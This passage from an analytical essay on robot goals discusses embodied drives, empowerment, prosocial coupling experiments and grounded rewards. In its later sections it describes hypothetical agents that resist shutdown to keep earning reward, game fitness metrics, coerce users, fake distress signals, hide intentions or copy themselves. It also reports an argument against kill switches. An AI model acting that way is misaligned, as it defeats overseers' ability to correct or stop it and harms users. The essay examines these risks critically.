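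Barker and Leonetti tested this in a small grid world with coloured objects. The agent explored at random for 50,000 steps without reward. The researchers then froze its world model and trained a separate policy inside it for each of four goals, such as going to the red key. After 100 updates, every policy succeeded in all its tests in the real environment. Training went about as well as it did with a reward predictor that had learned from the true rewards. It went less well when the researchers gave the reward to the last state of the plan, whatever the agent had done after reaching the goal.

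This is useful for an agent that first learns freely and later receives instructions from a person. But the test used one fixed environment and goals simple enough for random exploration to cover. The reward also depends on exact wording. "Reached the charger" appears in "almost reached the charger", so the narrator's sentences must avoid such overlaps. With harder goals, a policy might find imagined states that the translator describes wrongly, just as a planner can exploit mistakes in its model. Testing the policy in the real environment, as Barker and Leonetti did, would show whether this had happened.

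### Can a desire be independent of its domain?

The purpose framework assumes that a robot can carry a desire from one domain to another. In its formalism, the mapping from observations to desires doesn't depend on the domain, so the same function has to work for three apples in a basket, three pears in a bag and whatever the robot finds in an unforeseen domain. The definition of a mission is simple because it leaves the difficulty of handling different domains to this function. Dividing by 150 g was such a function, and it failed when the fruit changed.

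Experience in one domain often isn't enough to identify the right function. As long as the robot handles only apples, counting fruits and weighing them give the same answer. The robot needs examples from several domains, much as we need demonstrations under different dynamics to show that a learned reward is disentangled from them. Even then, the evidence supports using the function only in domains that differ in similar ways.

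The choice of dimensions can also fail in a new domain. The framework describes the purpose "some apples in a basket on the table" by the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A strong enough robot could satisfy this description by dragging the table to the basket. If somebody slices the apples, it isn't clear what the robot should count. This is another case of the concept extrapolation problem.

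The drives of Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues show how easily a desire can become tied to one domain. "Put the red apple on the right" makes sense at almost any table, but the drive for it, max(0, 0.5 − x_red), works only if x increases from left to right and the middle is at 0.5. If engineers mount the robot on the opposite side of the table and its coordinates turn with it, the drive sends the apple to the user's left. In the framework's terms, the formula is closer to a state-goal than to a desire. A builder should therefore save the instruction that the user confirmed, generate new drives from it for each new domain, and check them again.

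A builder can also test for domain-independence by collecting a varied set of states in each new domain, asking the person which ones are acceptable, and comparing the answers with the robot's. With plums, this test would have revealed the weighing rule before the robot put ten of them in the bag.

### How much mismatch is acceptable

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that nobody can fully align an open-ended robot with human values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values leaves room for interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach a robot every exception to them. The paper proposes asking when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, instead of only trying to maximise alignment. To be acceptable, the remaining risk of harm must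 be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it.

They compare this to designing a playground. Children will fall no matter what, so the designer limits the height of the equipment and puts soft ground underneath.

Their argument is convincing for broad human values but weaker for a narrow purpose. A person can check whether a robot accepts one, two and three pears, and the robot may get all three right. But they are right that closer alignment doesn't always make a robot more acceptable. A robot that agrees with its owner about 99% of states but accepts bleach stored with the fruit is worse than one that always takes out the third pear. A builder should therefore consider both the number of states where the person and the robot disagree and the harm in those states.

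The same mistake can also be acceptable in one job and not in another. A robot that miscounts pears leaves one on the table, but the same error with pills could kill somebody. In either job, the owner needs to be able to correct the mission once someone notices the mistake. This is much easier if the robot stores the mission as a readable instruction than if the mission is spread over 3,200 unlabelled counts, as in Pepper.

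## Are goals learned from experience safer than goals set from outside?

In the purpose framework, a robot gets most of its missions from people. Some researchers argue that a robot with needs and a body that can break may form more sensible goals from its own experience than a designer would give it, and that these goals may even include care for others.

The argument that goals learned from experience are safer combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that goals learned through a body stay within what that body can do, is partly true. The second is that such goals are good for people, and experiments so far give it little support. Agents with needs of their own learned to help a partner only after researchers made the partner's needs count as the agents' own.

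### Goals within reach

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that an agent's affordances, the possibilities for perception and action that an environment offers to its particular body, limit what it can perceive and do. A wheeled robot that works in a corridor has never been upstairs, so a preference it forms by counting its visits to each place can't favour the floor above, but a designer could easily write a goal that sends it there.

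Minai notes that agents also gain affordances through practice and tools, so these bounds can move. The larger problem is that a goal within an agent's reach can still be bad, like the hole that some of Sajid and colleagues' agents came to prefer.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the fullest case for the second claim. Their argument has five steps:

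1. An embodied agent is part of its environment, which can damage or change its sensors, its motors and even the process that chooses its actions.
2. Some states are terminal, meaning that nothing the agent does can get it out of them. Without effort, the agent drifts towards such states, as a robot does when its battery runs down.
3. To last, the agent needs a drive to maintain itself. Over long periods, this favours keeping many future options open.
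4. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so protecting their ability to act is often useful.
5. The boundary between the agent and its environment isn't fixed. The agent may come to treat whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself, including other agents.

The third step uses a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. If every action has a certain outcome, the empowerment over k steps is

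log₂(number of different states the agent can reach in k steps)

In the corridor, three moves from cell 3 can end in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A robot with a flat battery stays where it is whatever it tries, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment over a long enough horizon therefore has a reason to recharge, although nobody gave it a reward for doing so.

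The fourth step holds only when other agents are useful to the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that restricting others often backfires when agents depend on each other enough. But suppose somebody often stands in cell 4 and blocks the way to the charger. The robot could reach more states by locking that person out. If the same person also repairs the robot, it has a reason to keep them healthy and nearby, but no reason to let them take a job elsewhere. As Byrnes points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), an agent that gains from cooperating in 95% of situations won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%.

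In the fifth step, this useful cooperation has to become care. Christov-Moore and colleagues compare this change to the way social animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them. However, if an agent extends itself to whatever it can predict, it would extend itself to a reliable machine more readily than to a confused patient. This is a serious weakness because the intended uses include care of the elderly.

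### Do agents with needs help each other?

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents that regulate their own energy would learn to share food. In the simplest environment, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 0.1 probability of becoming low unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats.

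The possessor tries to reduce a drive, which is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when its energy is high and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 when it is low. In some versions, the researchers coupled this drive to the partner's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. The table gives the possessor's average drive after its next action, and lower is better.

| Action | Own drive only | Coupled drive |
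|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.37 |

If the agent with the food has only its own drive, it does better to eat. Coupling makes eating the worse choice, because the agent now incurs a penalty of 1.5 for leaving its partner hungry.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, the agent that has the food. Two had only their own drive, and neither learned to help, even though one could observe the partner's energy. The third had a drive coupled to the partner's but couldn't observe the partner, and it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. The fourth had the coupled drive and could observe the partner's energy, and it was more likely to pass food when that energy was low. Coupling was also necessary for helping in two environments where the agents could move.

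In a further test, the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from an outward expression, a list of five numbers. It learned to decode its own expressions and applied the same decoder to its partner. The possessor had to carry food from one end of a five-position grid to the other. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the possessor only had information about the partner's state, and for 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average with coupling and a trained decoder. The decoder worked on the partner because both agents produced expressions in the same way. A robot and a person produce expressions differently, so a robot that interpreted a face by analogy with its own signals could be badly wrong about what the person needed.

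Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result with a small hand-written controller whose weight on the partner's distress, λ, could be set directly. In a one-step task, the agent switched from eating to passing food at λ ≈ 0.91. In a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other, a coupled agent fetched the food, carried it past a hazard and handed it over at step 9. Its final energy was 0.605, compared with 0.745 when it kept the food, while the partner's rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or gave it an incorrect signal of the partner's energy.

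But coupling did not guarantee a rescue. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy and changed how much energy food provided, the agent did not help at any tested value of λ. An agent can therefore have a preference that favours its partner but be unable to act on it, which is another reason to assess ability and benefit separately.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an earlier version of Yoshida and Man's work as support, because care appeared when the agent's drive included its partner. But Yoshida and Man, not the agents, extended the drives. They chose the coupling and its weight of 0.5, just as a designer chooses a reward, so care in these experiments was a goal set from outside that acted through the agent's needs.

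The experiments don't rule out that care could develop in agents that depend on each other for longer. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional environment, an accident could immobilise an agent until its partner fed it, so each had some selfish reason to keep the other alive. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, help that came 500 steps later counted for less than 1% of its value. Sanyal's test is even less informative on this point because, with λ at 0, the partner's state could not affect the agent's score, so the agent's indifference followed from the design.

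Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a pet move around more. The agent maximised the variety of future actions and states, and had no explicit goal of helping. The researchers had included the pet's states in the agent's representation. Such an agent may help when the other needs freedom of movement, but it would also have a reason to open the gate for a dog that lives beside a motorway, where the dog could be hit by a car.

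### Preferences trained by survival

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn to balance its goals from the experience of staying alive. The agent lives in a 3-by-3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one for each action, and a battery refills its supply. It can move in four directions, collect something or ask for help, which ends the game.

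Liu and colleagues first trained a controller that could pursue fruit and energy in any proportion, and then froze it. They trained a second network to choose the proportion at each step, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived. They call these changing priorities emotional preferences, but they don't claim that the agent has feelings. They compared this agent with two hand-written rules, several fixed proportions and an agent trained directly on survival, and averaged the results over 200,000 games.

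| Method | Steps survived | Games with a request for help | Fruit collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference | 14.97 | 64% | 1.37 |
| Rule based on remaining energy | 11.81 | 90% | 1.47 |
| Rule based on remaining batteries | 14.53 | 100% | 1.24 |
| Best fixed proportion | 12.88 | 100% | 1.75 |
| Trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 3% | 0.09 |

The learned preference beat both rules, one of them narrowly. It also switched priorities sensibly, since no batteries were left to collect in 93.3% of the states where the agent gave fruit full priority. Learning from experience can therefore work better than a simple rule for balancing objectives that a designer has already chosen.

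The agent guided by the learned preference didn't survive as long as the one trained directly to survive. With n batteries, a game can last at most 6 + 5n steps, or 16 on average if each number of batteries is equally likely, so the directly trained agent did as well as the rules allow. The other agent could only use behaviours that its frozen controller already had. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two depends on how closely those behaviours can reproduce the best policy. The agent's abilities did limit its goals here, but the limit came from its earlier training rather than its body.

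The experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent would care about others, because the agent is alone in the grid. It does provide evidence about asking for help. Asking early shortens the game, and asking with the last unit of energy doesn't change its length, so survival alone never gives an agent a reason to ask. The agent trained only on survival almost never did. The other agents probably asked because their controller had learned from rewards that penalised running out of energy. A designer who wants an agent to involve people when it is in trouble would do better with a reward that makes asking worthwhile than with a drive to survive.

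### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose another way to base goals on experience. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interactions, using "grounded" rewards that measure real consequences, such as exam results or a user's heart rate. Human raters, by contrast, often judge an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who has eaten a cake can give more useful feedback on the recipe than an expert who has only read it, and an agent trained on such feedback might discover good recipes that the expert would have rejected.

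People would still influence the reward. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single number for the agent to maximise. The network would then adjust how it chose and combined those signals based on how satisfied the user reported being. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below.

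"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that learning from experience should make agents safer in some ways. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware fails or when it notices that it is upsetting people. Its reward can also change before a mistake becomes a disaster. In the paper's example, signs of human concern would lead the system to stop rewarding paperclip production before the agent used up the Earth's resources. The paper adds that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

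Silver and Sutton's third reason is that physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs real trials, for example, and delays like this may slow an AI's self-improvement. World models reduce these delays because an agent can practise in imagination, as Dreamer 4 did. Silver and Sutton also recommend world models, so the better their proposal works, the less they can rely on slow experience for safety.

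### Why accurate knowledge doesn't produce concern

Byrnes argues that a powerful agent trained this way would be indifferent to people by default. If its reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's health, it could force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

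The second level of optimisation doesn't solve this. Byrnes imagines it as a system that sets the weights on 100 measured signals, and he calls the space of possible settings a "snake pit". If every setting is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, a better way of choosing between settings doesn't help.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. Silver also says that much more research is needed and doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could manipulate signals of distress or happiness too. Sanyal's agent stopped helping when its information about the partner was wrong, so a coupled agent also depends on a signal it might be able to falsify. A robot whose drive is coupled to a person's apparent distress could learn either to relieve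 the distress or to hide it.

Byrnes's more basic point is that knowing what people want doesn't make an agent want them to have it. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and how he expects to get it, but that knowledge alone doesn't make the observer want him to succeed. Similarly, an agent's world model could predict people's feelings perfectly while its planner gave those feelings no weight. Yoshida and Man's second possessor is a simple example, since it could observe its partner's hunger but didn't share its food.

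People usually care about others, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which are part of most people's brain reward function. This also counts against the argument from embodiment. People without those drives have vulnerable, mortal bodies too, so vulnerability alone can't produce care. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function for AI probably exists, since humans can be both capable and compassionate, but says nobody knows what it is. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) proposes looking for it, partly by studying how the brain produces compassion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes still expects indifference unless somebody invents new techniques.

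These objections show that measuring real consequences isn't enough to make an agent safe, but they don't show that grounded rewards are worse than rewards based on human ratings, which can also go wrong. The additional risk comes from letting an agent pursue long-term goals in ways people don't understand. Silver and Sutton see this as a route to discovery, while MONA, a technique from researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to prevent it. Byrnes contrasts the two approaches, but agrees with Silver and Sutton that highly capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

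### An agent that wants to keep running

An agent with a drive to persist may resist being switched off. Suppose the corridor robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it is running, and its discount factor is 0.9. Running forever is worth 10. If an engineer pauses it now for five steps, its future reward is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 5.9. The robot would therefore accept any loss of discounted reward below 4.1 to avoid the pause.

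Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares priorities with people. Nobody has tested the first claim. The second assumes that the agent already shares people's priorities, which the argument was supposed to establish. A robot and its owner may both want to avoid damage and still disagree about whether the robot should be running.

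A builder can reduce the conflict by distinguishing bodily needs from a drive to persist. Yoshida and Man, like Metoyer, reward an agent for reducing its needs. The total reward is limited, so, ignoring discounting, an agent whose needs are already met gains nothing by running longer. A robot with this reward might resist being switched off when its battery is low, but it has no direct reason to resist when its battery is full. Liu and colleagues' reward of 1 for each step of survival gives it a direct reason to resist even then.

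Almost any long-term goal can lead to the same conflict, even if a designer wrote it and the agent has no need to survive. Byrnes notes that developers usually fix an agent by watching it, switching it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. This works until the agent is good enough at planning to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. It might then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's plan to correct rewards by trial and error depends on the same cycle, so it becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.

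### Keeping a way to correct the goal

Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make agents harder to interpret. Goals learned from experience can make both problems worse, because a preference like Pepper's is hard to read and edit. If the agent is still learning, new experience may also undo a correction.

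A learned goal can still be readable. Liu and colleagues' network outputs the priority of each named objective, so a person could inspect the priorities at every step or replace them. In Sanyal's controller, a single number determines how much the partner's distress counts. Builders who want a robot to learn from its own needs can keep such controls outside the part that learns. This makes correction easier, but the designer still sets part of the goal.

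### Alignment within limits

Minai argues that people should not expect to control generally intelligent agents completely. To be useful in an unpredictable world, an agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, but these also allow it to disobey and deceive. Minai also expects such an agent to need basic drives, including self-preservation. The achievable aim is "bounded alignment", behaviour that almost everybody affected finds acceptable almost all the time. We expect about as much from well-behaved people and trained animals.

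This is a reasonable description of how people live with each other, but the comparison has limits. Minai expects there to be millions or even billions of such agents. If a million agents each make 100 decisions a day and 99.99% of these are acceptable, they still make 10,000 unacceptable decisions a day. The standard also needs a limit on how bad those decisions can be. Minai expects that artificial agents could copy their minds and outthink their owners, which a disobedient dog can't do.

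Minai considers built-in kill switches counterproductive and futile for agents that learn and act independently. That may be true of agents far more capable than people, but it is not a reason to build a corridor robot without a kill switch, which the robot could not bypass. Without kill switches, people would depend heavily on the agents' values, and Minai accepts that those values could fail under stress or after harmful influences.

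To make those values more robust, Minai proposes teaching them in stages, as children learn them, with lessons that become more complex as the agent's abilities grow. This differs from training a capable model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards. It also differs from leaving an agent to form its values through its own needs, because somebody chooses the lessons at every stage. Minai doesn't test the proposal, but a first experiment could give two groups of agents the same bodies, needs and total amount of teaching, and teach one group from the start and the other only at the end. Researchers could then put both groups in situations where helping uses energy and nobody rewards it.
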